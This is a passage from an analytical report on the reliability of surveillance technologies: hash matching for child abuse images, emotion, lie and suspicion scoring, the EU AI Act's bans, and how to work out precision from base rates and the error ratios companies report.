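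In 2021 Apple proposed to check pictures being uploaded to iCloud using its own hash, NeuralHash. Its engineers said that the system would flag an account only after about 30 matches. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism. In the KU Leuven test, NeuralHash produced 12 false matches among the 202,599 face photographs and missed 64.7 per cent of similar pictures. Apple's plan also accepted near matches, which would have reduced the misses and increased the false matches. Requiring 30 matches would have prevented most accidental accusations, but it would not have stopped Apple, or a government putting pressure on Apple, from changing what the phones looked for.

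Much of the argument therefore depends on whether the tools can be reused to find other content. Hash-matching systems can be, because they search for whatever is on their list. PhotoDNA can turn any picture into 144 numbers, and the Counter Extremism Project has already used eGlyph, a tool based on PhotoDNA, to find extremist videos. Child Safety in Europe's *Fact check Top 9 claims made on the Regulation to fight CSA* (2023) says that the tools find only abuse material and that detecting anything else would require designing entirely different ones. That is partly true of classifiers, which need new training examples for each subject, but it is wrong about hash matching.

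*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) argues that safe places for abusers and a world of insecure technology are both possible, but neither is inevitable. For now, European regulators have not required client-side scanning. Ofcom said in November 2026 that it has no powers over devices, and EU negotiators have provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of their proposed rules, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

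### What to ask about the list

An overseer should first find out which organisation or organisations control the list. NCMEC supplies hashes to many companies, and companies also share hashes with one another through Project Lantern, a programme run by an industry group, according to NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*. Each list should have a written definition of what belongs on it. Farid says that every picture on the first PhotoDNA list showed a child under 12 in an explicit sexual act and that human moderators had vetted each one three times. A list that has since grown to millions of entries may not meet the same standard. National laws also differ, and Sweden told the European Commission that some of the reports it receives do not describe crimes under Swedish law.

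Who may add entries matters because one mistake affects everyone who shares that picture. Wrongly listing a popular joke image could produce thousands of false reports in a day. Meta says it has an alert for sudden large clusters of matches, which should catch such a case. It would not catch the deliberate addition of a leaked document that only a few journalists have. The agency or company should log who added each entry, who checked it and why, and be able to remove mistakes. Requiring child-protection organisations in two countries to submit the same picture independently would make it harder for one government to add other material.

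Auditing the list is difficult because nobody can tell from a hash what the picture shows, and the law restricts who may look at the originals. Wilde notes that independent researchers cannot get access to PhotoDNA's database. Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn told the European Commission that their analysts check hashes or the items linked to them, but these checks are internal. For an outside audit, someone with legal authority would have to view the original pictures for a random sample of entries. If that person found no mistakes among 300 entries, up to 1 per cent of the list could still be wrong, which is 90,000 entries on a list of nine million. Finding none among 30,000 would lower that limit to about 900.

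With client-side scanning, the inspector must also confirm that phones use the list the auditor examined. The auditor can publish an exact hash of the approved list, and the inspector can compare it with the exact hash of the list on ordinary phones. If anyone has added even one entry, the hashes will differ.

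## Judging claims to detect emotion, lies and suspicion

An auditor who doubts a hash match can compare the two pictures. A claim that a caller is angry, is lying or deserves suspicion is much harder to check. Only the caller knows what he feels, investigators may never learn whether he lied, and "suspicious" may not describe any fact about him. Vendors can present all three claims as the same kind of score next to a name. An overseer therefore has to ask what the software measured and where its developers got the answers they trained it to treat as correct.

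### How software arrives at an emotion

Voice software cuts speech into pieces of a few seconds and measures pitch, pace, loudness and how they change. Older programs calculate these with fixed formulas. Recent ones start from a model trained on thousands of hours of speech, then learn which patterns go with which labels. The result may be a category such as "anger", or a position on three scales: arousal (calm to excited), valence (negative to positive) and dominance (weak to strong).

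According to *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026), sound is a better guide to arousal than to valence, which depends more on the words. A father shouting with joy over his daughter's exam results may have much the same pitch, pace and loudness as a man shouting at a debtor. A claim that a caller sounded agitated therefore deserves more credit than a claim that he was angry.

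Video software finds the face in each frame, measures movements such as a lowered brow, and assigns an emotion to the combination. Anyone with the recording can check whether the brow moved, but the emotion is an inference. Vision-language models go straight from the picture to an answer, so they may leave no measurements to check.

Text software usually scores sentiment, meaning how positive or negative the words are. The simplest method looks up words in a list that people have rated and averages the ratings it finds. On a scale from −1 to +1, "This traffic is horrible, I hate it" might score −0.7, from "traffic" (−0.3), "horrible" (−0.9) and "hate" (−0.9). "Lovely house. Your kids get home at four, don't they?" might score +0.7, from "lovely" (+0.9), "house" (+0.5), "kids" (+0.6) and "home" (+0.8). The second message could be a threat, yet it scores much higher than a complaint about traffic.

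A language model asked to look for threats would probably flag the second message as dangerous, but one asked only for sentiment might still label it friendly. Sentiment is a poor sign of threat even when measured accurately, because people can threaten politely and most people who sound furious threaten nobody. Negative sentiment about an army, a government or an employer is often just an opinion. The Israeli lists of Palestinians who had expressed anger at the occupation show what can happen when an agency treats such sentiment as grounds for arrest.

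Word lists also fail on short replies. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) applied a well-known list to dialogue from the television series *Friends*. In 20.5 per cent of the lines, none of the words were on the list. These lines averaged 2.4 words and were mostly replies such as "Okay". An auditor should ask what score a product gives such lines, since a default of "neutral" would look like a measurement.

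### Whose emotion the labels record

All of this software learns from labelled examples, and the labels rarely come from the person who had the feeling. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou et al., 2026) lists the source of the labels in 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. In 26 of the 28 acted collections, the labels include the emotion the actor meant to portray. In all seven collections of natural speech, the labels record only the emotion listeners thought they heard. Depending on the collection, software trained on these labels therefore learns either how actors perform anger or which voices sound angry to strangers.

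Listeners often disagree about the emotion in a voice. In MSP-Podcast, a large collection of clips from English podcasts, at least five people rated each clip, and about 20,000 clips ended up without an agreed label (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025, *MEDUSA*). Testers often leave such clips out. A monitoring system has to handle ambiguous callers too, so a test limited to agreed clips overstates how well it will work in use.

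El-Tawil and her co-authors measured the gap between how speakers sounded to listeners and how they said they felt. They trained models on listeners' ratings of podcasts, then tested them on 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own state right after talking. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score of about 0 means none. On arousal, the voice model scored 0.48 against outside listeners' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. On valence, the best model scored 0.34 against the speakers' ratings.

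They also found an exception when people talked about things that mattered a great deal to them. A language model's estimates of valence then reached 0.8, compared with close to zero on matters of little personal importance. This result needs confirming, because the same model also judged which passages mattered and the researchers reviewed only a tenth of those judgements. If it holds, software could be fairly good at recognising that someone is unhappy about a divorce but nearly useless on the small talk that fills most phone calls.

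Video shows a similar gap. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested a vision-language model on people working with a robot. The model's descriptions had a similarity of 0.860 to those of human observers, but only 0.693 to what participants in a second study said they felt. Some of the difference may come from participants misremembering, because they reported their feelings after the task.

A high score on an emotion test can be genuine and still prove little about feelings. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models with four psychology experts who had rated 2,500 portraits for the intensity of 40 emotions. It reports that models can score below or above the experts' level of agreement, depending on how testers read the models' answers. But the portraits are computer-generated images of people who do not exist, so the test can only measure agreement with the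 experts' impressions.

### Results on natural speech and video

The best public test of emotion recognition in natural speech is a 2025 challenge run at Interspeech, a speech-research conference. Its organisers, Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), report in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* that 93 research teams took part. Teams had to sort podcast clips into eight emotions. The 3,200 test clips were divided evenly among the emotions, so guessing would be right about 12.5 per cent of the time. The score was the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the eight emotions.

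The organisers' own system scored 32.9 per cent. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues won with a score of 43.2 per cent and the same accuracy. Dutta, Balaji and colleagues (2025, *ABHINAYA*) came fourth with 41.8 per cent and reached 44.0 per cent after they finished training one of their models. These systems do far better than guessing, but the winner still disagreed with the listeners on more than half the clips.

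Results differed greatly between emotions. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, from Dutta and colleagues' own evenly balanced test. The recording-only model received the audio, the words-only model received an automatic transcript, and the full system combined five models.

| Emotion | Recording only | Words only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 63 | 40 | 63 |
| Sad | 51 | 41 | 56 |
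| Angry | 51 | 32 | 51 |
| Surprise | 37 | 33 | 43 |
| Neutral | 37 | 31 | 40 |
| Disgust | 32 | 33 | 36 |
| Fear | 17 | 29 | 26 |
| Contempt | 14 | 22 | 23 |

The system was worst at recognising fear and contempt, which are among the emotions a security agency might care about most. The words-only model did better on both than the model that received the recording, so a product sold as voice analysis may rely heavily on the transcript, and errors in the transcript will then affect its results. The test contained as many frightened clips as neutral ones, but neutral clips were almost 26 times as common in the training data. On ordinary calls, most flags for fear would probably be wrong.

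Emotion detection works much better on acted speech than on natural speech. Zhang and colleagues trained the speech language model Qwen2-Audio on each of their collections separately, and its average macro-F1 was 66.0 per cent on acted speech and 40.1 per cent on natural speech. Without that training, the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On 11 collections, the best and worst of five prompts gave results more than 20 points apart, and on one the gap was 49 points. If analysts write their own prompts, an agency may get different emotions from the same call, so they should all use one tested prompt.

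Jing and Laban found a similar drop with a newer OpenAI model, gpt-audio-1.5. Its accuracy reached 90.7 per cent on scripted sentences performed by actors, but fell to between 54 and 61 per cent on the dialogue from *Friends*, and to about 54 per cent on unscripted opinion videos when it was given only the transcript. It gave no usable answer for about one opinion clip in seven, and the accuracy figure excludes those clips.

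There is only weak evidence for a claim that vendors of voice analysis might make, that a speaker's tone reveals what the words hide, as in sarcasm. Adding the recording to the transcript lowered the model's accuracy on *Friends*, from 60 to 58 per cent with one prompt and from 61 to 54 with another. Jing and Laban also found that in all three collections the model made more errors when the emotions in the words and the voice disagreed. The effect was modest, and in some collections it disappeared when they measured the disagreement with a different tool. Human listeners also struggled with these clips, and two people asked whether the words and voice matched agreed only moderately.

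Models also recognise emotion poorly in video. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 6,500 short clips. The average recognition score was 29.4 per cent, and the best, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 39.3 per cent. Gemini did not receive the sound, which probably lowered its score, and later models may do better. A vendor who relies on a later model should be able to show results on clips like the agency's own, with a separate figure for each emotion.

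### Other languages and cultures

Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, adapted a model trained on 104 hours of English podcasts to Taiwanese Mandarin using small amounts of local speech. With 10 hours of Mandarin, the adapted model matched one trained on about 100 hours of Mandarin at predicting arousal, with correlations with listeners' ratings of 0.62 and 0.61 respectively. For valence, it needed 20 hours to catch up, and its correlation was then only 0.36. The model trained on about 100 hours of Mandarin did no better on valence, so a shortage of local recordings explains only part of the weakness.

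The results cover only two languages, but if a vendor says its product works in any language, buyers should ask for separate arousal and valence results in each one. If only arousal carries over, the product can find raised voices in Somali or Tamil calls, but its "hostile" label would need much more evidence.

### The dispute about faces

Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals. According to basic emotion theory, which Paul Ekman made famous, a few emotions such as anger, fear and happiness have characteristic facial expressions that people share across cultures. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, examined how reliably scowling indicates anger across people and cultures. It concluded that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but that angry people often do something else and people also scowl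 for other reasons, such as concentrating.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* summarises a later meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People who reported one of the six classic emotions showed the expected facial expression about 22 per cent of the time, and the correlation between facial expression and measured emotion was 0.31. Software that relied on these expressions would therefore miss most episodes of emotion, even if it detected every facial movement perfectly.

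*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* argues that many facial expressions are social signals. An "angry" face may convey condemnation and a "sad" one disappointment, whatever the person feels. On this view, a scowl during a video meeting may signal disapproval of the last speaker's proposal.

Defenders of a partial link between emotion and expression replied that researchers had looked at too few emotions and too few kinds of expression. Alan Cowen and three colleagues made this case in *Mapping the Passions* (2019), and larger studies followed. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded how people in North America, Europe and Japan responded to 2,185 emotional videos. The average facial response to a video was a very good predictor of the average feeling it produced, and many facial movements had similar meanings across cultures. But expressions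 in Japan were often subtler, and individuals varied a great deal.

In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, tens of thousands of people in six countries imitated facial expressions and reported what the movements meant to them. The study found 28 distinct dimensions of expression, whose meanings were 63 per cent preserved across the countries. This is good evidence of shared meaning, but people were describing faces they had made on request. Cowen, who co-wrote both studies, founded Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring emotional expression.

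*More than just smiling*, a later study of 22 positive emotions, partly supports each side. It found 13 distinct facial patterns, some of them shared by two emotions, but no specific facial behaviour for five of the emotions, including admiration.

Researchers still disagree about why facial expressions vary. Defenders of basic emotions point to cultural rules about what to show, deliberate control and differences in facial muscles, while sceptics doubt that there is a fixed expression underneath. People judging these claims do not need to settle this. Even the strongest evidence that expressions follow regular patterns concerns averages over many people, whereas monitoring is used to judge one person at one moment. Software might predict fairly well how amusing 100 viewers found a film on average and still be wrong about a particular viewer.

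### Lies

Unlike a claim about someone's emotions, a claim that someone lied can sometimes be checked against a fact. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, provides the standard estimate of how well people detect lies. It combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. People without special aids were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, because people tend to believe what others say. Those with relevant jobs, such as police officers, did no better than others. An overseer therefore cannot treat an officer's sense that a caller was lying as independent confirmation of the software's score.

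Voice stress analysis is meant to do better by measuring small changes in the voice that supposedly accompany the stress of lying. Even a perfect measure of stress could mislead, because an innocent person accused of a crime may be under more stress than a practised liar. Kelly Damphousse's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) describes a field study that the US National Institute of Justice funded in an Oklahoma County jail. Interviewers asked 319 new arrestees about recent drug use, two voice stress programs analysed the answers, and urine tests showed who had told the truth. On average, the programs caught 15 per cent of the people who lied and wrongly labelled 8.5 per cent of the truthful ones as deceptive.

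In a group of 100 people of whom 15 lie, the programs would classify about 80 correctly, while a program that called everybody truthful would classify 85 correctly. A vendor could still make these results sound good by advertising 80 per cent accuracy.

The equipment did seem to make people more honest. About 14 per cent of those interviewed lied about their drug use, compared with about 40 per cent in an earlier study of arrestees without voice analysis. This effect depends on people knowing about the machine and believing it works, so it would not help an agency that scores calls secretly.

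Software that analyses the words of a statement does better in the laboratory. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023), Riccardo Loconte and colleagues trained a Google language model on true and false statements about people's opinions, memories and plans. When the training data covered all three subjects, the model classified about 79 per cent of new statements correctly. When it was trained on two subjects and tested on the third, its accuracy fell to about chance. It had apparently learned how people lie about particular subjects rather than any general sign of lying. An agency would always face this problem, because suspects lie about matters on which no laboratory has collected statements.

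Several research teams reported impressive results detecting lies in a small collection of video clips from real trials. Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes (2022) then showed in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection* that the proportion of lies differed between men and women in the collection, so software could beat chance by recognising the speaker's sex. A buyer should therefore ask for results on people, topics and recording conditions that the developers did not use in training, and for proof of who was lying that does not rest on an investigator's opinion.

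### Suspicion scores

Suspicion has no objective test. It describes the state of mind of the person who suspects, and two experienced officers may reasonably differ about the same call. Developers who want to train a suspicion score have to use a substitute, such as calls that analysts marked, people whom police investigated, or arrests. Each of these reflects a decision by the authorities, so software trained on them predicts whom the agency would have suspected and reproduces any prejudice or bad habits behind those decisions.

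An overseer should ask the vendor to name the event that a score predicts and the date by which it should happen, as in "This person will receive a delivery of drugs within 30 days." Without an event and a date, no test can show that a claim such as "This person has a risk of 0.82" is wrong.

Suspicion scores based on past investigations can also seem accurate because officers keep looking where they looked before. Suppose a town has two groups of 1,000 callers who speak different dialects, and 20 people in each group deal drugs. Last year officers listened to 500 callers from the first group and found 10 dealers, and listened to 100 from the second and found 2. Software trained on these 12 known dealers will rate the first dialect as five times as suspicious. If officers then divide their time in proportion to the scores, they will again listen to 500 and 100 callers, find about 10 dealers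 in the first group and 2 in the second, and conclude that the software was right. If they instead listen to 600 callers from the first group only, they will find about 12 dealers, all in that group, and the next version of the software will rate the first dialect as even more suspicious.

The counts of dealers are misleading because they depend on how many people the officers checked. The officers found 2 dealers per 100 callers checked in each group, which shows that the dialects do not differ. An auditor should therefore compare the number of dealers found per person checked, and should have officers check some callers at random without seeing the scores.

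In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, into an algorithm that predicts where crime will happen. It would have sent officers mostly to areas they already policed heavily, and would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The same bias can arise when an algorithm scores callers instead of places.

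Combined scores can hide this loop. Suppose a system calculates risk as follows, with each part between 0 and 1:

Risk = 0.5 × anger in the voice + 0.3 × negative words + 0.2 × earlier flags

A caller with 0.4 for anger, 0.3 for words and 1 for an earlier flag gets a combined score of 0.49, which the system flags if the threshold is 0.45. Without the earlier flag the score would have been 0.29, so the system flags this caller because it flagged the same person before. The weights may also be guesses, since there is no correct answer to adjust them against. An inspector should ask for the separate parts of every combined score and remove earlier flags to see which alerts remain.

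The EU's AI Act restricts how such scores can be used to predict crime. According to the law firm Freshfields, Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that assess or predict criminal behaviour solely from profiling or personality traits. Software may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A police force could argue that a single suspicious payment takes its score outside the ban, and a court would have to decide how much the payment contributed.

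### Emotion software at work and the EU ban

Companies have sold emotion software to employers for years, and call centres were early customers. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the insurer MetLife used a program from Cogito that showed call-centre staff a coffee cup when they sounded tired and a heart when they needed to show more empathy. In 2022 Zoom began to offer sales teams an analysis of the sentiment in their recorded meetings, and more than two dozen rights groups asked the company to stop work on emotion tracking.

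The recruitment company HireVue announced in 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its video interviews. Microsoft said in 2022 that it would withdraw features that inferred emotions from faces, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). The ban was not in the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The Act's preamble cites limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which closely match Barrett's criticisms. It also mentions the imbalance of power between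 employers and workers, which would remain even if the software improved. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The Commission's non-binding guidelines say that inferring emotion from written text falls outside the ban. They treat inferring emotion from the way someone types as within it, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. The table applies these rules to some common cases.

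| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring an employee's mood from voice or face in a video meeting | Banned |
| Scoring a job applicant's face in an interview | Banned |
| Looking for stress or burnout in employees' voices | Banned, because the medical exception does not cover general well-being |
| Scoring an employee's mood from the words of chat messages | Outside this ban |
| Detecting that a pilot is tired | Outside this ban, because tiredness is a physical state |
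| Scoring customers' anger on a support line | High-risk but allowed, if it does not track the staff |
| Police scoring emotion in the voice on a tapped call | High-risk but allowed |

An employer could therefore comply by switching off the voice analysis and scoring the transcript of the same meeting, although a transcript is no better evidence of what an employee feels. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that a system may also detect a smile but may not conclude that the person is happy. An inspector should look at what the product stores and displays, because a manager could use a field called "smile rate" as a happiness score in an appraisal.

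The exceptions are narrow. Medical use means treatment with approved medical devices, and safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot rely on the safety exception to prevent fraud or theft. Data collected under an exception cannot be used for another purpose.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it is unclear whether the ban covers products with another main purpose, such as a meeting transcriber that also infers emotions. It is also unclear whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, so a vendor might claim that software predicting who is about to resign is not covered. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions too.

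The Act is much looser for police and intelligence agencies. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. Organisations that use emotion recognition must normally tell the people exposed to it, unless they use it lawfully to detect or investigate crime.

Data protection law can cover cases that the AI Act does not. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank for using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees on recorded calls, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The authority applied the EU's general data protection rules without classifying the voice data as biometric, so the same reasoning could apply to an employer that scores emotion from written messages.

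## Working out how many flagged messages are innocent

Testers already know which messages are innocent when they measure recall and the false-positive rate. A judge looking at a flagged message wants to know how likely it is to be innocent. To work that out, she also needs the base rate, which is tiny for most of the things that monitoring systems look for.

### From error rates to precision

Call a message guilty if it is what the system is looking for, and innocent if it is not. Suppose a service scans N messages and a share p of them are guilty, so that there are pN guilty messages and (1 − p)N innocent ones. If the recall is r, the system flags rpN guilty messages. If the false-positive rate is f, it also flags f(1 − p)N innocent ones. Dividing the guilty messages flagged by all the messages flagged gives the precision, and N cancels out:

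Precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If a detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent scans a billion messages, 1,000 of them guilty, it flags 900 guilty messages and misses 100. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,999,000 innocent messages, or about a million. Its precision is therefore about 0.09 per cent, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is right.

A flag from this detector is strong evidence of guilt, because it multiplies the odds that a message is guilty by r/f, which is 900. Before the scan the odds were 1 to 999,999, and after a flag they are 900 to 999,999, or about 1 to 1,111. The flagged message is still almost certainly innocent because it was so unlikely to be guilty before the scan.

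The table keeps the same detector and changes only the base rate.

| Guilty messages among those scanned | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% |

In the last row, better recall would barely raise precision. Even a detector that caught all 1,000 guilty messages would have a precision of only 0.1 per cent. Precision improves substantially only if the false-positive rate is very much lower. For half the flags to be right, f(1 − p) must equal rp, so f must be about 9 in 10 million, some 1,100 times lower than 0.1 per cent. For 99 flags in 100 to be right, f would have to be about 9 in a billion.

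To support a claim of such a rate, a vendor would have to test about 3.3 million innocent messages without a single false flag. By the rule of thumb for samples with no errors, that result would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 9 in 10 million.

### False flags for one person

People underestimate a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent because they imagine a single message. Someone who sends 50 innocent messages a day sends 18,250 a year, of which the system would wrongly flag about 18. On any given day, that person has about a 5 per cent chance of having at least one message wrongly flagged. A service with 10 million such users would produce 500,000 false flags a day.

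Some users would get far more than 18 false flags. The calculation spreads the errors evenly across users, but real detectors repeat the same mistakes. A parent who sends bath-time photographs to the grandparents, or someone who speaks a dialect that was rare in the training data, might be wrongly flagged every week.

A service can reduce the problem by waiting for several flags before anyone looks at an account, as Apple planned to do. If a service waited for three flags in one day, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly pick out about 7 in every 1,000 users each year. But errors on similar messages are not independent, so forty pictures from the same afternoon at the beach could trigger three flags as easily as one.

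### Thorn's claim

In November 2025 the European Commission reported on the voluntary scanning of messages for child abuse. On classifiers for new images, it repeated Thorn's claim that its software can be set to a precision of 99 per cent, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The word "meaning" treats one figure as following from the other, which it does only at a particular base rate. Rearranging the precision formula gives that base rate:

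p / (1 − p) = (f × precision) / (r × (1 − precision))

With a recall of 90 per cent, the right-hand side is (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.01), or 0.11, so p, the share of scanned items that are abuse material, is about 10 per cent. The Commission gives no recall for the 99 per cent setting, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. For both of Thorn's figures to hold, p would have to be about 9 per cent even with perfect recall, and about 17 per cent with a recall of 50 per cent.

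Microsoft told the Commission that in 2024 it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified just over 26,000, or 0.00027 per cent, as abuse material. If a detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent had scanned those items, it would have correctly flagged about 23,400 and wrongly flagged about 9.6 million, so about 0.24 per cent of its flags would have been correct. For 99 per cent of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent item in 40 million.

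Microsoft's figure is probably too low, because a company can count only the abuse it finds. If Microsoft missed nine items in ten, the true share would be 0.0027 per cent, and the detector's precision would rise to about 2.4 per cent, still far below Thorn's figure.

Thorn may have measured both numbers honestly on a test set in which a tenth of the images showed abuse, and the numbers may also hold on a file-sharing site popular with abusers. The Commission took the claim from a company announcement of May 2021 and left out the proportion of abuse images. Without that proportion, nobody can apply the claim to private messages.

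The Commission also uses "accuracy" for different measures. It reports that the social app Yubo detects grooming with 87 per cent accuracy, meaning that moderators confirmed that share of its flags (its precision). A few lines later it quotes research in which grooming detectors were 92 per cent accurate, meaning that they classified that share of all conversations correctly. By the second measure, a program that flagged none of the billion messages would be 99.9999 per cent accurate.

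### The error ratios that companies reported

The EU rules that allowed this scanning required companies to report the number and ratio of errors for each technology they used. Five companies sent data for 2024. The table shows the ratios the Commission published and how each company calculated its own.

| Company | Error ratio | What the company counted | What it divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | 10 items that reviewers did not confirm as abuse | 1,834 items flagged by hash matching |
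| LinkedIn | 0% | 0 account restrictions reversed | 0 appeals |
| Meta | 0.12% | About 1,800 items restored after appeal | About 1.5 million items it had acted on |
| Yubo | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action | Cases flagged as grooming |
| Microsoft | None | Too little data, it said | |

The figures do not show that Meta's system is about four times as accurate as Google's or a hundred times as accurate as Yubo's.

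Google's ratio is the easiest to interpret. Its reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items the software had flagged, so the precision was 99.5 per cent. This is good evidence that hash matching can be precise even when abuse images are very rare, because its false-positive rate can be many thousands of times lower than a classifier's. But the figure covers only hash matching, and because it is based on ten errors, the true share of flagged items that were innocent could easily be anywhere between about 0.3 and 1 per cent.

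Google reported 503 accounts for sending at least one abuse image in 2024. In the same year, 216 users complained about a suspension, and Google reinstated 19 of them. If those 19 were among the 503, Google reversed its decision on nearly 4 per cent of the reported accounts, seven times its error ratio for items. Google gave no reasons for the reinstatements. Some may have involved a correctly matched image but the wrong person, for example if someone else had taken over the account.

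Meta counted only the mistakes that it corrected after a user appealed. Users appealed about 76,900 of its decisions, roughly 5 per cent of the 1.5 million items it acted on, and it restored 1,800 of those items. The ratio of 0.12 per cent is therefore based on counting the 95 per cent of decisions that nobody challenged as correct. Some innocent people will have been too ashamed to appeal, or will have opened a new account instead. If the unchallenged decisions were wrong as often as the challenged ones (2.3 per cent), Meta would have made about 35,000 mistakes. That estimate could be too high, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal.

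The success rate of appeals to Meta also fell, from about 13 per cent of the items in 2022 to 4.6 per cent in 2023 and 2.3 per cent in 2024. The matching software may have improved, different people may have appealed, or Meta may have judged appeals more strictly. The European Commission warned in its first report, in December 2023, that ratios based on appeals do not necessarily match what statisticians mean by false positives, but it included them in another table two years later.

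Yubo's 13 per cent is the worst figure in the table, but one of the more informative, because it covers grooming and new images, which are much harder to detect than known pictures, and because moderators checked the flagged cases without waiting for a complaint. Yubo identified 3,742 cases of grooming in 2024. If these were the 87 per cent that it confirmed, its moderators also opened about 560 conversations in which they found nothing to act on. Not all of those conversations were necessarily innocent, since a moderator may have been worried by one but lacked grounds to suspend anyone.

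LinkedIn's "0 per cent" comes from dividing zero by zero, which is undefined. Elsewhere the Commission lists one complaint to LinkedIn in that year, so the number of appeals may not have been zero. Microsoft gave no ratio but reported reversing its first decision on 34 items. The Commission does not state whether those items came from the EU.

None of these ratios measures missed cases. A company could raise its threshold until it found only the most blatant tenth of the abuse on its service, and its error ratio would improve. Yubo's 87 per cent would look the same whether the company had found nearly all the grooming on its app or very little of it.

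The companies also didn't publish enough for an outsider to calculate a false-positive rate, which is the number of flags that reviewers rejected divided by the number of innocent items scanned. Google published the number of rejected flags but not the number of items scanned, and Microsoft and LinkedIn did the reverse. If any of them had published both, the Commission could have tested the precision formula on real messages.

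The companies did not use the standard reporting form that the Commission had adopted on 25 November 2024, arguing that it came too late in the reporting period. Each company also combined the errors of all its technologies into one figure, although the rules required separate figures. The Commission concluded that the companies had failed to meet their obligation to use the form and that their data are still hard to compare.

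### Germany's 99,375 reports

The best-known figure in the European debate comes from the German police. American companies send their reports of suspected abuse to NCMEC, which forwards those concerning Germany to the federal criminal police, the BKA. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 of these reports, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law, according to *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), a joint press release by the German interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) and the BKA. The other 99,375 reports, or 48 per cent, were not criminally relevant.

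Critics often treat this as the error rate of the scanning software. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer contrasts the companies' ratios with an "actual error rate" of 50 to 75 per cent, which he attributes to the German police and a former EU commissioner. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who is suing to stop voluntary scanning. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reports that Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of the German parliament, called almost half of the reports false.

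The BKA's figure reflects a legal judgement. According to the leaflet for the *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte zum Nachteil von Kindern und Jugendlichen*, the BKA's annual survey of sexual offences against minors, staff first decide whether a report is criminally relevant, then identify the place with jurisdiction and pass the case to the local police. Hash-matching software can correctly match a picture to an American list even if German law does not forbid the picture. Neither the press release nor the leaflet explains why the BKA set reports aside, so the 99,375 could include software errors, lawful pictures and reports with too little information, in unknown proportions.

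Not all of these reports come from scanning private messages. Across the EU, 36 per cent of NCMEC's reports for 2024 came from chat, messaging or email services, while 41 per cent came from social media and gaming platforms, including their built-in chat functions. The Commission notes that NCMEC's figures for each country do not separate these sources. A calculation that uses the German total to judge message scanning therefore includes reports that may have started with a public post.

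The share of relevant reports has hardly changed. The number of reports almost quadrupled from 55,635 in 2020, but about half were relevant in both 2023 (89,336 of 180,287) and 2024. In June 2026, after the EU's legal exception for scanning had lapsed, the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day and finding slightly more than half of them relevant, Meister reports. A lasting difference between American and German rules could explain the steady share, as could software that keeps making the same mistakes.

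*BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA falsely accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos. The article is illustrated with a still from a 1988 documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer, captioned as not being child pornography. The police had evidently not looked at the videos, and they admitted the error only after the journalist asked about it.

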